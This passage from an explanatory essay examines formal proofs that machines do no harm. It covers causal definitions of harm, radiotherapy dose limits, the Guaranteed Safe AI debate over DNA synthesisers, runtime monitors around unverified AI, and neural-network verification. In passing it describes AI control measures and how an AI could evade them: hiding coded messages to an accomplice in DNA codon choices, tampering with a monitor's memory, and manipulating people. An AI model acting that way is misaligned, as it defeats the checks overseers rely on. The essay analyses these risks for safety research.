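- the value of the outcome is below d;
- the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

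They speak of "strict harm" if, in addition, the alternative would not have led to something even worse.

Much of the difficulty is in defining "caused". If an overdose kills a patient minutes before a heart attack would have, simply comparing the outcomes with and without the overdose shows no harm, because the patient dies either way. Beckers and colleagues would hold fixed the fact that the heart attack did not kill the patient, and then remove the overdose. The patient lives in that scenario, so the overdose counts as the cause of death.

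Under this definition, the Tyler overdose is a strict harm if the default is survival, because the correct dose would have left the patient alive. The refusal can also be a harm, since a failure to act can be a cause. But a hospital might reply that patients with such tumours often die, so the default should be lower.

Beckers and colleagues describe a similar dispute about software that reads brain scans. The software is more accurate than doctors overall, but it misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family compares this with what a doctor would have found, while the hospital accepts only comparisons with what could have happened under the best overall policy. The definition does not settle the dispute, but it shows that the two sides disagree about the default, which Beckers and colleagues consider an advantage. That may be true in court, where people can argue about the default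 after the event, but a proof needs the default to be set beforehand.

The verdict also depends on which alternatives the model includes. In another of their examples, a self-driving car swerves into a fence and injures its driver, Bob, because it would otherwise have hit a stationary car and injured him more severely. If the model contains only these two options, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob says he could have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes that option, the car strictly harmed him. An engineer could therefore make a proof succeed by leaving an option out.

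### Where the two causal definitions disagree

Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug according to the guidelines, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. Beckers and colleagues think the doctor clearly harmed the patient, though accidentally. But under Richens and colleagues' definition, the harm is zero if following the guidelines is the default action. The same would be true if a correct dose of radiation killed a patient with unusually sensitive tissue.

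Richens and colleagues object in turn that the rival definition classifies some harmless actions as harmful. They add that it is intractable for all but simple models and cannot handle their drug example, where the dose varies continuously. Beckers and colleagues agree that deciding whether harm occurred is intractable in general, but they expect the models needed in practice to be small. That expectation is plausible for reconstructing a single accident, but less plausible for a proof about a therapy machine, which has to cover every dose and setting.

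Proving that a machine does no harm in one sense would not prove that it does no harm in the other, whichever side is right about the allergic patient.

### What a proof of "no harm" would still need

An engineer using either causal definition would need a value for each outcome, a default, a list of alternatives, and a model of how each patient responds. The patient model was already the weak point of the insulin proofs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), which restates both kinds of definition for AI agents, assumes that experiments track whether a situation is good or bad.

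Guarantees become feasible if people define harm narrowly enough. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) concerns software that gives an expert a set of possible answers. The software causes harm when the expert would have been right alone but is wrong with its help. This definition involves one kind of mistake and one obvious default, the expert working alone. Under certain assumptions, people can then use data on past decisions to find settings that keep the average harm below a chosen limit. This result is useful, but it limits only the average, so the software may still mislead an expert in a particular case, whereas the invariant for the dose cap covered every run.

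### Replacing harm with a list of hazards

Safety engineers usually avoid the broad term. They list the hazards, decide how likely each may be, and then show that the system deals with each one. Rushby (2010), in *Formalism in Safety Cases*, writes the argument in a form that a theorem prover can check. Slightly simplified, it is

(the claim suits the system and its use) AND (the system handles every hazard on the list) ⇒ the system is safe.

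His example has three hazards. The engineers eliminate one by formal verification and estimate the probabilities of the other two from a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to the combinations of faults that could produce it. One of these two hazards could be catastrophic, so its probability must be at most one in a million per year. The prover checks the logic in seconds.

This approach avoids much of the five-step argument. "The beam is on and the turntable does not fit the beam settings" is true or false of the machine's state, and the machine can read both facts. The hazard also arises inside the machine, before any long chain of consequences begins. Engineers can forbid it without forbidding treatment or overestimating anything. However, they prove only that the hazard is absent, and someone still has to connect the hazard to the patient's life.

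### How "life-threatening" becomes 25%

In radiotherapy, a well-known attempt to make this connection is *Medical accelerator safety considerations* (1993), a report by Task Group 35 of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM). The report sorts dose errors into classes by how severely they could injure a patient. JASTRO, the Japanese society for radiation oncology, gives the version of the classes below, in which an organ's tolerance dose is the dose it can receive without an unacceptable risk of serious damage.

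| Class | Possible result | Rough guide |
|---|---|---|
| I, type A | An overdose that could directly contribute to a life-threatening injury | An excess of at least 25% of a critical organ's tolerance dose |
| I, type B | An injury that does not threaten life | An excess of 5 to 25% of an organ's tolerance dose, or any underdose |
| II | Little danger of injury | – |

An engineer can use such a table to relate a dose cap to the term "life-threatening". Suppose a critical organ has a tolerance dose of 45 Gy, so that type A begins at an excess of 11.25 Gy. A clinic plans 30 sessions of 2.00 Gy, and the software provably keeps each one at or below 2.20 Gy. The total excess is then at most 6 Gy. If the organ's excess is no greater than the tumour's, the error stays in type B. The same cap would not rule out a type A error in the neutron treatment in Seattle, where each of the 16 sessions of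 1.15 Gy could rise to 2.20 Gy. The total excess would be 16.8 Gy, or 37% of the same tolerance dose, even before allowing for the greater damage that neutrons do.

JASTRO also lists a scale of patient outcomes, from errors that staff caught before they reached anyone, through temporary harm that required treatment, to permanent disability. This scale is closer to what people mean by harm, but staff can apply it only once the outcome is known. The dose classes are cruder but available while the beam is on.

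The percentages are crude because they don't account for how much dose an organ can tolerate. If the plan gives an organ 44 Gy and the machine delivers 46, the organ is over its tolerance of 45 Gy, but the error is only 4.5% of the planned dose and falls below type B. If the plan gives the same organ 10 Gy and the machine delivers 22, the organ is far below its tolerance, but the error is type A. JASTRO presents the percentages as a guide and expects people to consider the organ, the dose per session and the total dose.

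The classification also depends on which dose the 25% refers to. The American classes are usually quoted relative to the prescribed dose. For a prescription of 60 Gy, type A would then begin at an excess of 15 Gy, so an excess of 12 Gy would be type B. Relative to a tolerance dose of 45 Gy, type A would begin at 11.25 Gy, so the same excess would be type A.

JASTRO's version classifies all underdoses as type B, so a machine that refused to treat a curable cancer would count as causing, at worst, an injury that does not threaten life. The classes fit errors in a treatment that takes place much better than they fit a refusal. A proof that no type A error can occur would establish something valuable about overdoses, but a patient whom the machine refused to treat could still die.

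### Why people have to judge whether the list is complete

Rushby's prover does not work out what the hazards are. The list enters the argument as an assumption of the form

the hazard analysis is good ⇒ the hazards are exactly H1, H2 and H3.

Human reviewers read the analysis and, if they approve it, add a statement that it is good. The prover can report that the conclusion depends on this statement, but it cannot check whether the statement is true. In the Seattle safety case, the experts' signed notes about the relays had the same role.

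Rushby considered a more ambitious version, in which the prover would pick out the real hazards from all potential ones. He rejected it because it implies that there is an objective set of potential hazards, and he thinks no such set exists. People find hazards with checklists, structured discussions and experience of past accidents. These methods make omissions less likely, but none of them includes a way to tell whether every hazard has been found.

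Barroca and McDermid likewise write that it is generally accepted that nobody can fully demonstrate that a specification rules out every catastrophic failure, because nobody can know that they have identified all the threats. They are more confident about the later stages of development, since a written specification limits what the designers and programmers have to consider. A proof also benefits from this limit, because it has to cover only the threats that somebody has written down.

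A tool can prove a weaker kind of completeness by searching a model of the machine for every route to one stated bad event. Rushby recommends such searches even for very abstract designs, because human analysts tend to follow only the routes they think likely. Such a search might have helped with the Therac-25, whose manufacturer left programming errors out of its safety analysis.

However, the search covers only what is in the model, and few engineers would have included Panama's double loops before the accident. They could add double loops to the list afterwards, but reviewers would still have to judge whether the longer list was complete, and they would be no better able to prove it.

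## Can models of the world extend proofs to harm caused by AI?

A list of hazards covers only dangers somebody has thought of. Some AI researchers therefore want to add a world model, a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings. A verifier could then calculate the consequences of an action nobody had considered. These researchers worry mainly about future AI systems that may be better than people at finding ways to cause harm.

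In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed that powerful computers should run only programs that carry a proof that they obey agreed rules. They think this is probably the only way to keep control of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) set out a broader framework. Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and Joseph Halpern, who co-wrote one of the definitions of harm in the previous section.

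Both papers use the example of a DNA synthesiser, a machine that builds strands of DNA to order. Laboratories need these strands for research and medicine, but someone could also order the genes of a deadly virus. A narrow guarantee for this machine, similar to the dose cap, might be that it cannot make any sequence on a given list. A broad guarantee, similar to "does nothing life-threatening", might be that it cannot make anything harmful.

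### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In guaranteed safe AI, a safety specification defines which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that the AI system satisfies it, provided that the world model is right. The dose-cap example had these parts on a small scale. Its world model was the assumptions about the beam and the sensor, its safety specification was the limit of 2.20 Gy, and its verifier was the solver.

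Dalrymple and colleagues want to do the same for AI systems that act in much less predictable surroundings. Their definition is demanding, because the world model should cover all potential future effects that matter to the specification. How much this requires depends on the specification. For the list, write x for the ordered sequence and L for the list. The property is

for every order x: the machine makes x ⇒ x is not in L.

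The control program can read both x and L. This property relates the program's input to its output, and people can verify such properties without a world model.

The proof also needs assumptions about the physical machine, just as the dose cap needed one about the sensor. For example, it must assume that nobody has swapped the bottles that hold A and T. If someone had, an attacker could order a listed virus with every A and T exchanged. The program would not find this sequence on the list, and the machine would build the virus.

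The broad claim has a different form:

for every order x: the machine makes x ⇒ the probability that x leads to harm is at most b,

where b is a limit that people choose. The program can't read this probability from the order. The world model has to supply it, using what the sequence does in a body and what people might do with it.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

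| Part | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the property holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

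The list needs only a level 3 specification and no world model if it is a claim about the control program alone. "Nothing harmful" needs a specification at about level 6, which covers comprehensive properties that are hard to express formally.

A strong guarantee requires a verifier at level 8 or above, but these levels do not all demand certainty. At level 9, the verifier may prove an upper limit on the probability of failure. The framework also allows for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

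(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose the synthesiser's model is wrong for at most one order in a million. The proved property then has at least a 99.9% chance of holding for all of 1,000 orders, but this minimum falls to about 90% for 100,000 orders.

Someone still has to establish the one-in-a-million error rate. Testing could support it with 95% confidence only after about three million orders without an error, which is the old problem of testing for rare failures. The formula also treats errors as random, whereas an attacker would search for the orders where the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues cite hostile users as a reason not to rely on tests, and that reason also limits the use of a failure rate that comes from tests.

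### Which claim the advocates make

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) criticised the synthesiser proposal. He maintains a popular tool for testing software and likes formal verification, but he thinks its advocates in AI safety claim too much. He said that Tegmark and Omohundro wanted synthesisers to verify that DNA is safe for humans, and that this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Andrew Dickson made a similar criticism the same year in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Ammann (2025), another author of the 2024 framework, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

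One reply to these critics is that they attack a broader claim than the advocates made. The original wording supports this only in part.

Tegmark and Omohundro imagine terrorists who use AI to design a virus and hire a laboratory to make it. With provably safe technology, they write, AI for biochemical design would make only designs that were "provably safe for humans", and synthesisers "would not operate without a proof of safety". Hatfield-Dodds applied the first phrase to the synthesiser, though the paper uses it about the design software. But both phrases are in the same sentence, and the surrounding text doesn't limit "safety" to a list. Elsewhere, Tegmark and Omohundro argue more modestly that provable safety is worth pursuing before anyone can specify "Don't harm humans", because easier properties, such as those in cybersecurity, would already help.

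Dalrymple and colleagues make both claims. They make the narrow one when they include synthesisers that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens" among the tasks they consider easy to specify. One of their worked examples makes the broad claim in probabilistic form. It describes an AI system that must reject any sequence someone could use to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances harmful to health, accept sequences with beneficial uses, and verify that the risk of harmful applications stays below a conservative limit.

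In a comment on Ammann's response, Omohundro wrote that he and Tegmark had assumed a "whitelist" of safe DNA sequences, chosen for instance by a biosafety board, rather than an automatic system for deciding which DNA is safe. They wanted to ensure that AI could not make the machine produce anything not on the list. A whitelist makes the proposal far more feasible, but the 2023 passage about the terrorists does not mention one.

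| Claim about the DNA | Who makes it | Where the judgement about harm comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The machine makes nothing on a list of pathogens | Dalrymple and colleagues, among the easy tasks | The people who write the list |
| The machine makes only approved sequences | Omohundro, in his comment | The biosafety board |
| A virus made from the sequence cannot enter a human cell | Ammann | A model of viral proteins and cell membranes |
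| The risk of harmful applications is below a limit | Dalrymple and colleagues, in their worked example | A model of how molecules cause disease |
| The design is provably safe for humans | Tegmark and Omohundro, about design software | A definition of safety that they do not give |

The first two claims are both narrow, but they protect against different things. The terrorists in the scenario use AI to design their virus, so it may not be on any list of known pathogens. Even a known virus is easy to alter, since a sequence of 1,000 letters has 3,000 variants that differ from it by a single letter. Screening for exact matches would miss all of these variants, and looser matching would also reject harmless relatives of the virus.

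A list of approved sequences would block a new virus, but it would also block every new sequence a researcher needs until the board reviewed it. The board would also have to consider combinations, because laboratories can join short strands into longer ones. If it approved every possible strand of 20 letters, someone could in principle assemble almost anything from them. The proof would guarantee that the machine follows the board's decisions, but people would still have to judge what is harmful.

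### Does a useful model have to be exact?

The central one of Dickson's five main objections is that a proof concerns a model of the world, not the world itself. Ammann quotes his example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that its onboard software would run as designed, but no proof that the craft would land safely, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer.

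Dickson argues that the worst threats are too complex to model. To predict whether a new virus is dangerous, he says, scientists would have to simulate an entire human body in molecular detail, starting from measurements of the body that nobody can obtain. Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally that adding a world model only replaces the original problem with the problem of showing that the model matches reality.

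Ammann replies that a model can be right without being exact. If it states that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, it is right whether the temperature is 20 degrees or 49. Such a model is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it includes everything that can happen, and perhaps some things that can't. The assumption that the dose sensor is accurate to within 2% worked the same way, since the engineer did not have to know the exact error or the starting state of every part of the sensor.

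For DNA, she proposes checking whether a virus could enter a human cell. Scientists would pair each protein that the viral genes encode with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the pair could let the virus in. Each model would cover only a patch of the cell's membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If a virus had ten proteins and human cells had 3,000 relevant surface proteins, there would be 30,000 pairs to check. If none of them allowed entry, the virus could not infect a person.

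This answers part of Dickson's case, because it replaces the simulated body with many small calculations. But each calculation has to rule out entry, and one missed pair could let a dangerous virus through. The test also covers only one kind of harm, so it could pass a toxin that makes holes in cells from outside, or a virus that destroys wheat. It would reject some useful gene therapies too, because they have to enter cells to work. Ammann accepts this last drawback and says the full scheme is beyond current capabilities.

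She would allow a flagged sequence if scientists had an antibody that neutralises the protein, so that the machine rejects fewer useful sequences. Hospitals would be able to make the antibodies, and a monitoring system would look for threats in the environment. This might be good policy, but it changes the guarantee, because the machine could now make dangerous sequences and people would be safe only if the monitoring worked and the antibodies reached them in time. A proof of safety would need a model of hospitals and supply chains as well as cells.

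Dalrymple and colleagues concede something close to Dickson's point about starting conditions. Even a perfect model of physics, they write, would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because that also depends on facts about human cells. Scientists have to infer those facts from data and allow for uncertainty. They also argue that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good answer to the complaint that a model might be wrong, but it does not show that a model that allows for enough uncertainty to be sound would still permit an AI to do anything useful.

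In a comment on Ammann's response, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that sound overapproximations are feasible without being vacuous, or so cautious that they rule out nearly every action. Another commenter asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, which a proof would need if the AI might manipulate people.

Ammann considers the approach unpromising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. She recommends it for areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates use such areas to argue that the approach is feasible, but use the dangers of powerful general AI to argue that it is important, though he adds that different people often make the two arguments. The complaint still has some merit, because a proof about an electrical grid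 doesn't show that we can control an AI system that can also talk to people.

### Proving things about the AI and about the actual machine

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that nobody can usefully verify the AI models themselves. Even a small one contains a few billion numbers, far too many for existing tools. Engineers could simplify the task by treating a computer's rounded numbers as exact, but the results would be irrelevant to the real model.

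In their replies, Ammann and Omohundro largely agree about large models. They say the framework does not depend on such proofs, because the AI only proposes an action and the verifier checks the proposal. This is right for the list of sequences, since the verifier can check an order without knowing why the AI placed it.

An AI system could, however, hide a message in a DNA order that passes the check. DNA encodes proteins in groups of three letters, and several groups can stand for the same component. By choosing among them, an AI could send a coded message to an accomplice without changing the protein. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the proposed solution is the only one that meets the specification, so that the AI could only give that answer or decline. For DNA, the specification might demand the alphabetically first sequence that encodes the protein. But this would prevent researchers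 from choosing another version, even if it worked better in a particular cell.

Tegmark and Omohundro hope to go further and replace neural networks, the learned programs behind most current AI, with ordinary software that people can verify. They expect AI tools to extract this software from the networks. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that the extracted software would perform as well as the networks at the tasks where machine learning is best. He also warns that a system restricted to answering questions is easy to turn into one that acts, because a user can ask it which action to take next and have a robot carry out each answer.

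Dickson's remaining objections concern the actual machine and the help that AI can offer. A laboratory may receive a valid proof about a synthesiser without knowing whether it describes the synthesiser they bought. Ammann suggests using cryptography to link a proof to a particular system, along with tamper-resistant hardware. These methods could show that the approved program is running, but not which chemical is in each bottle. Tegmark and Omohundro propose sensors that detect interference and cause the machine to erase its secret keys or destroy dangerous materials, though the sensors would then be part of the trusted base.

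Dickson expects AI to help with proofs but much less with models and specifications, where he sees the main difficulty. He argues that if writing those requires AI far beyond human ability, the help will come too late. Ammann expects narrower AI assistants to draft models and find gaps in them, while human experts audit the results. The Signal project fits both views, since AI wrote the proofs but the team still spent most of its effort on specifications.

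### What the completeness theorem implies

Tegmark and Omohundro also offer a mathematical argument that safety requires proof. It relies on Gödel's completeness theorem for first-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics. According to the theorem, if a statement is true in every structure that satisfies a set of axioms, the axioms prove it. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it.

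The theorem itself implies only that if the axioms do not prove a property, some structure satisfies the axioms and violates the property. That structure need not be the machine in the laboratory. Suppose the axioms for the synthesiser do not specify what is in the bottles. They cannot prove that the machine never makes a listed virus, because they allow for swapped bottles. The real machine may still be safe if its bottles are correct and nobody can reach them.

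The opposite error, wrongly assuming in the axioms that the bottles are correct, is more dangerous, because the property can then be proved even though a machine with swapped bottles can still make the virus. The theorem shows only what follows from the axioms, which may not describe the world. The same problem limits their claim that even a superintelligent AI "can't do what is provably impossible", since the AI could do it if one of the assumptions behind the proof is false.

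Tegmark and Omohundro support their argument by noting that even the largest computers have finitely many states. For a computer considered alone, the argument holds if the axioms describe each state and step exactly, because either some run makes a listed sequence or checking every state proves that none does. But this reasoning does not need Gödel's theorem, and the check may take far too long. The reasoning also does not cover bottles, cells or people, which are not among the computer's states.

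Without a limit on memory, the argument can fail even for software. A control program could search every possible proof for a contradiction in its own axioms and order a listed virus only if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program never orders the virus. But by Gödel's *incompleteness* theorem, consistent axioms that are strong enough for arithmetic can't prove their own consistency, so they can't prove that this program is safe. The completeness theorem still gives a structure in which the virus appears. That structure contains extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number, and the virus appears only at a step with such a number, which no attacker could make a real machine reach.

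In his comment on Ammann's response, Omohundro makes the weaker claim that a complex system without a formal proof of safety is "very likely to be unsafe". This is a claim about engineering, and its truth doesn't depend on what Gödel's theorem implies. The many bugs that researchers found in unverified compilers are some evidence for it.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a different worry from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. This is unlikely to matter for a synthesiser because, as Dalrymple and colleagues argue, there is good reason to think that current theories are completely accurate in certain domains. A wrong assumption about a bottle or a human cell is much more likely to cause a failure.

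### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest practical question about the framework is whether anyone can build it. In Britain, Dalrymple launched a programme to try to build it at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body. The programme has £59 million in backing, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. One part develops a language and platform for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. The original plan also included a machine-learning part, and ARIA's *Funded projects* describes a third part for applications such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

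ARIA has since changed these plans considerably. It sought a single team for the second phase of the machine-learning work. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* scheduled the team's work from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027, and DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists a budget of £18 million. But late in 2025 ARIA turned away from this plan and expanded the work on the language and tools instead. It later decided to focus the applications mainly on cybersecurity, and published a call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), on 20 May.

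The programme's leadership also changed, with Dalrymple becoming an adviser and Ammann the director, but ARIA says the core mission, a mathematical toolkit for giving assurance about AI, has not changed.

The move towards cybersecurity brings the programme closer to properties that software can read and further from models of the body. This fits the critics' view of where proofs work best. But it is weak evidence about what is possible, because an agency can move its money for many reasons. ARIA has said that success will depend on showing that its "gatekeeper", the component that checks an AI's proposals, works in a safety-critical domain.

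Ammann gives one example of a physical system that relies on a simplified model, a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. Its developers trained it in a simulation that used three extra springs to represent contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber. She says this was good enough for the robot to beat most people. But she notes that the simulation has no certified limit on its error, so the robot is not an example of guaranteed safety. A robot can also win a match while missing some balls, whereas a single mistake by a synthesiser could release a virus.

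### Results that would change minds

In his comment, Hatfield-Dodds said that he would love to see a demonstration project, even if it meant losing a bet. To test the narrow claim, researchers could build a synthesiser that checks orders against a list of prohibited sequences, prove that check correct, and let hostile experts control the AI that places the orders. The experts could then try to tamper with the machine, including its bottles. If they obtained a listed sequence, they would reveal a false assumption or a faulty proof. If skilled teams kept failing, Dickson's doubts about linking a proof to an actual machine would be much weaker. Neither result would show whether anyone can prove that a new sequence is harmless.

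Researchers could use Ammann's cell-entry test to examine a somewhat broader claim. They would finish the model, then apply it to viruses discovered afterwards and to a sample of ordinary laboratory orders. A single virus that infects people but passes the test would show that the model is not sound. If the test caught every such virus and still accepted most of the useful orders, advocates would have evidence that the kind of overapproximation Hatfield-Dodds considers infeasible is possible. If it caught every virus but rejected most of the useful orders, the synthesiser would be safe but of little use, like a therapy machine that never turns on its beam, and Hatfield-Dodds would be right about this case.

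## Can a proved limit hold around an AI component that is not proved?

Ammann and Omohundro suggest checking an AI's proposals instead of the AI itself. Engineers can apply this idea to a therapy machine with a runtime monitor, a small component that checks each command or reading during operation and blocks unsafe ones. The monitor compares each command the AI proposes with a fixed limit. If a command fails the check, the machine takes a safe fallback action, such as switching off the beam.

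### Why the AI itself needs no proof

The engineer proves one statement about the monitor and the fallback together:

for every state that satisfies the invariant, and every command the AI could send: the next state also satisfies the invariant.

Because the proof covers every command, including absurd ones, it holds regardless of how the AI chose the command, what data it learned from, or whether an attacker has taken it over. It also stays valid when developers retrain the AI, as long as the new version has no other way to reach the hardware. The dose-cap proof likewise assumed nothing about whether the ordinary stop at 2.00 Gy would act.

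Suppose an AI program chooses the dose rate for each beam, and call its request q, in grays per second. With the earlier example's sensor and delays, the monitor can keep the dose at or below 2.20 Gy by commanding the beam off at a reading of

T = 0.98 × (2.20 − 0.06q).

If the AI requests 0.10 Gy per second, T is 2.15 Gy, as before. If it requests 1 Gy per second, T is just under 2.10 Gy. T must not drop below 2.04 Gy, the highest reading a correct session can produce, so the monitor should refuse any rate above about 1.97 Gy per second. The proof needs one new assumption, that the beam never delivers dose faster than the AI requested.

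### What the guarantee depends on

Every command that reaches the hardware has to pass through the monitor. If the AI can write to the monitor's memory or reset the dose counter, the proof no longer applies to the machine. A kernel such as seL4 can keep the AI's memory apart from the monitor's, and the wiring can ensure that only the monitor controls the relay.

The limit needs the same protection. Each treatment needs its own limit, and a clinic can't use 2.20 Gy for everyone, since the patient in Pennsylvania was due to receive 5.2 Gy in each session. If the AI planner sets the limit, an error that doubles the dose can also double the limit.

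The monitor also needs accurate readings that the AI cannot influence. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb, 2026) describes a system by Hunt and colleagues in which a guard replaces a learning program's unsafe actions with safe ones. The system locates dangerous objects with an image-recognition program trained on only a few labelled examples, which puts a learned component inside the trusted base. If that component misses an object, the guard may allow an action that the proof was meant to exclude.

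Finally, the fallback must be safe. Hunt and colleagues' guard picks the replacement at random from the safe actions. In radiotherapy, a random gantry angle could respect the dose cap and still send the beam through healthy tissue. Switching the beam off is a better fallback because the dose stops rising within 50 milliseconds. An aircraft cannot safely shut down in flight, so Cofer and colleagues, whose work Newcomb also reviews, added a backup planner to the monitor of a collision-avoidance system that uses a neural network. They started from a formal specification and generated the code that selects a safe flight plan, with a proof of correctness after each step.

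Stopping an insulin pump is a safe fallback only if the monitor intervenes early enough, because insulin keeps acting for hours. Engineers can express this requirement with a control barrier function, which gives every state a score and counts it as safe if the score is at least zero. From every safe state, at least one action must lead to another safe state. For the dose cap, the score could be the room left under the cap, 2.20 − d − 0.001k, and the beam-off command always keeps it from falling below zero. For the insulin pump, the score would have to come from equations that model the patient, and those equations may not fit.

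### Two faulty plans

Much of the AI in radiotherapy runs before the beam comes on. Programs outline organs and tumours on scans, predict what dose a good plan could achieve in each part of the body, and propose machine settings, which staff then review. In adaptive treatment, software adjusts the plan to the day's images while the patient lies on the couch, so staff have less time to find mistakes.

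Suppose a session should deliver 2.00 Gy, with 0.40 Gy from each of five directions, but an AI planner asks for 4.00 Gy from each, or 20 Gy in all. A monitor that acts only on the measured dose stops the beam during the first field, at no more than 2.20 Gy. This may save the patient's life, but the whole dose has come from one direction, and the healthy tissue on that side may have received more than five times the intended dose. It would be safer for the monitor to also add up the planned doses and reject the plan before treatment starts.

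Suppose the AI outlines healthy tissue instead of the tumour and plans 30 sessions of 2.00 Gy. The monitor never intervenes because no session comes near the cap. The property proved in Seattle also holds because the machine's settings match the plan. After six weeks, the healthy tissue has received 60 Gy, and the tumour may have received very little.

Limits for individual organs may not help. If the monitor takes the outlines from the same AI, and the AI has drawn the spinal cord two centimetres out of place, the monitor checks the dose in the wrong place. An engineer could instead require a doctor to outline the tumour separately, and have the monitor hold any plan in which the two outlines differ by more than 5 millimetres. This rule is easy to state and prove. Whether it protects the patient depends on the doctor's outline, which is a better check if the doctor draws it before seeing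 the AI's version.

### How a proof passes through a neural network

Engineers can also try to prove something about the network itself. A neural network passes numbers through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by learned numbers called parameters and adds up the results. Many networks then apply a function called ReLU, which changes negative numbers to 0 and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

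One property to check is that a network's output stays within limits for every input in a given range. Another is stability, meaning that small changes to an input, such as slight noise in an image, don't change the network's answer. A third is that the output moves in the right direction when an input rises, as in the tests of networks that predict glucose.

A toy network suggests a dose y from a single number x between 0 and 4. It has two neurons, a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(x − 2), and its output is y = a − b. An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 2.20.

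The simplest method passes ranges through the layers. Since x is between 0 and 4, a is between 0 and 4 and b is between 0 and 2, so y is between −2 and 4. This range is correct but too loose to prove the limit, because its upper end combines the largest a with the smallest b, which never occur together.

More precise methods keep track of how each neuron depends on x. Here a equals x, because x is never negative, and b is never less than x − 2. Therefore

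y = a − b ≤ x − (x − 2) = 2,

which proves the limit. In larger networks, such straight-line bounds are often still too loose. A tool then splits the problem into cases, for example x below 2 and x above 2, and calculates bounds for each case separately. Every further split can double the number of cases. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the best tools seem to be converging on this combination of straight-line bounds and splitting.

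### What the verification competition shows

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the latest round, which ranked 13 tools. The table lists some of the networks in that round.

| Network | Parameters | Property to check |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | The controller is stable within a given region |
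| Filter for chatbot questions | About 4,000 | Reworded versions of a sentence stay in the same class |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | About 13,000 | The turn advice obeys ten safety rules |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same when each pixel changes by up to 1/255 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when chosen pixels change |

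The table lists the sizes of the networks entered, but the tools did not necessarily prove the properties. Some of the problems for VGG-16, the largest network, are easier than its size suggests because they change only a single pixel. Transformers are the type of network behind language models, and the two in the table were deliberately kept shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. Even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is tens of thousands of times larger than these two.

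The results of the 2025 round show that the tools are useful within such limits. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the winner proved 1,493 properties in the main track and found counterexamples to another 1,082. Three other tools together gave 62 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Of these, 55 came from a tool that samples inputs, and its developer says its "proofs" are not strictly sound.

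Rounding causes subtler errors. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the hardware rounded numbers differently. A proof that treats the network's arithmetic as exact can therefore miss a violation on the real machine. Only some tools account for rounding.

AI has begun to write the verification tools too. Ladner and colleagues report that vibecheck, which placed second in the 2026 competition, came from two months of work with Claude Code. A bug in such a tool could produce a false proof, so the tool belongs to the trusted base. Kaulen and colleagues list requiring tools to output proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. A small independent program could then check those proofs, as Lean's kernel does.

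### What a proof about the network leaves open

A proof of stability does not show that the network's answer is right, because the network may outline the same wrong tissue however the noise in the scan varies. The proof also applies only to scans close to those already checked. Engineers could rerun the check for each new patient, but it would still test only stability.

To prove that an outline is correct, engineers would need a formal description of what a tumour looks like in pixel values. Galois' *Formal methods + AI* makes the same point about stop signs, and argues that machine learning excels exactly where people lack a good definition of the system. If engineers could write down precisely which pixels belong to a tumour, they would have much less need for a neural network to find it.

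A small verified network can also monitor a larger one. The paper on the chatbot filter in the table suggests using verified models to screen what users type before it reaches a larger system. One of its two data sets concerns requests for medical advice. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers ranges of those numbers. If a dangerous request produces numbers outside the checked ranges, the proof does not apply to it, which is the same problem that untrustworthy sensors pose.

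Genin and colleagues, in another study that Newcomb reviews, suggest a more promising combination. They divided the critical situations for an aircraft's collision-avoidance network into small regions and identified those where its commands were provably safe. An engineer could let the network act only in the proved regions and use a fallback in the others. This works for collision avoidance because people can calculate which commands are safe. They could do the same for a network that controls the dose rate, but not for one that locates the tumour.

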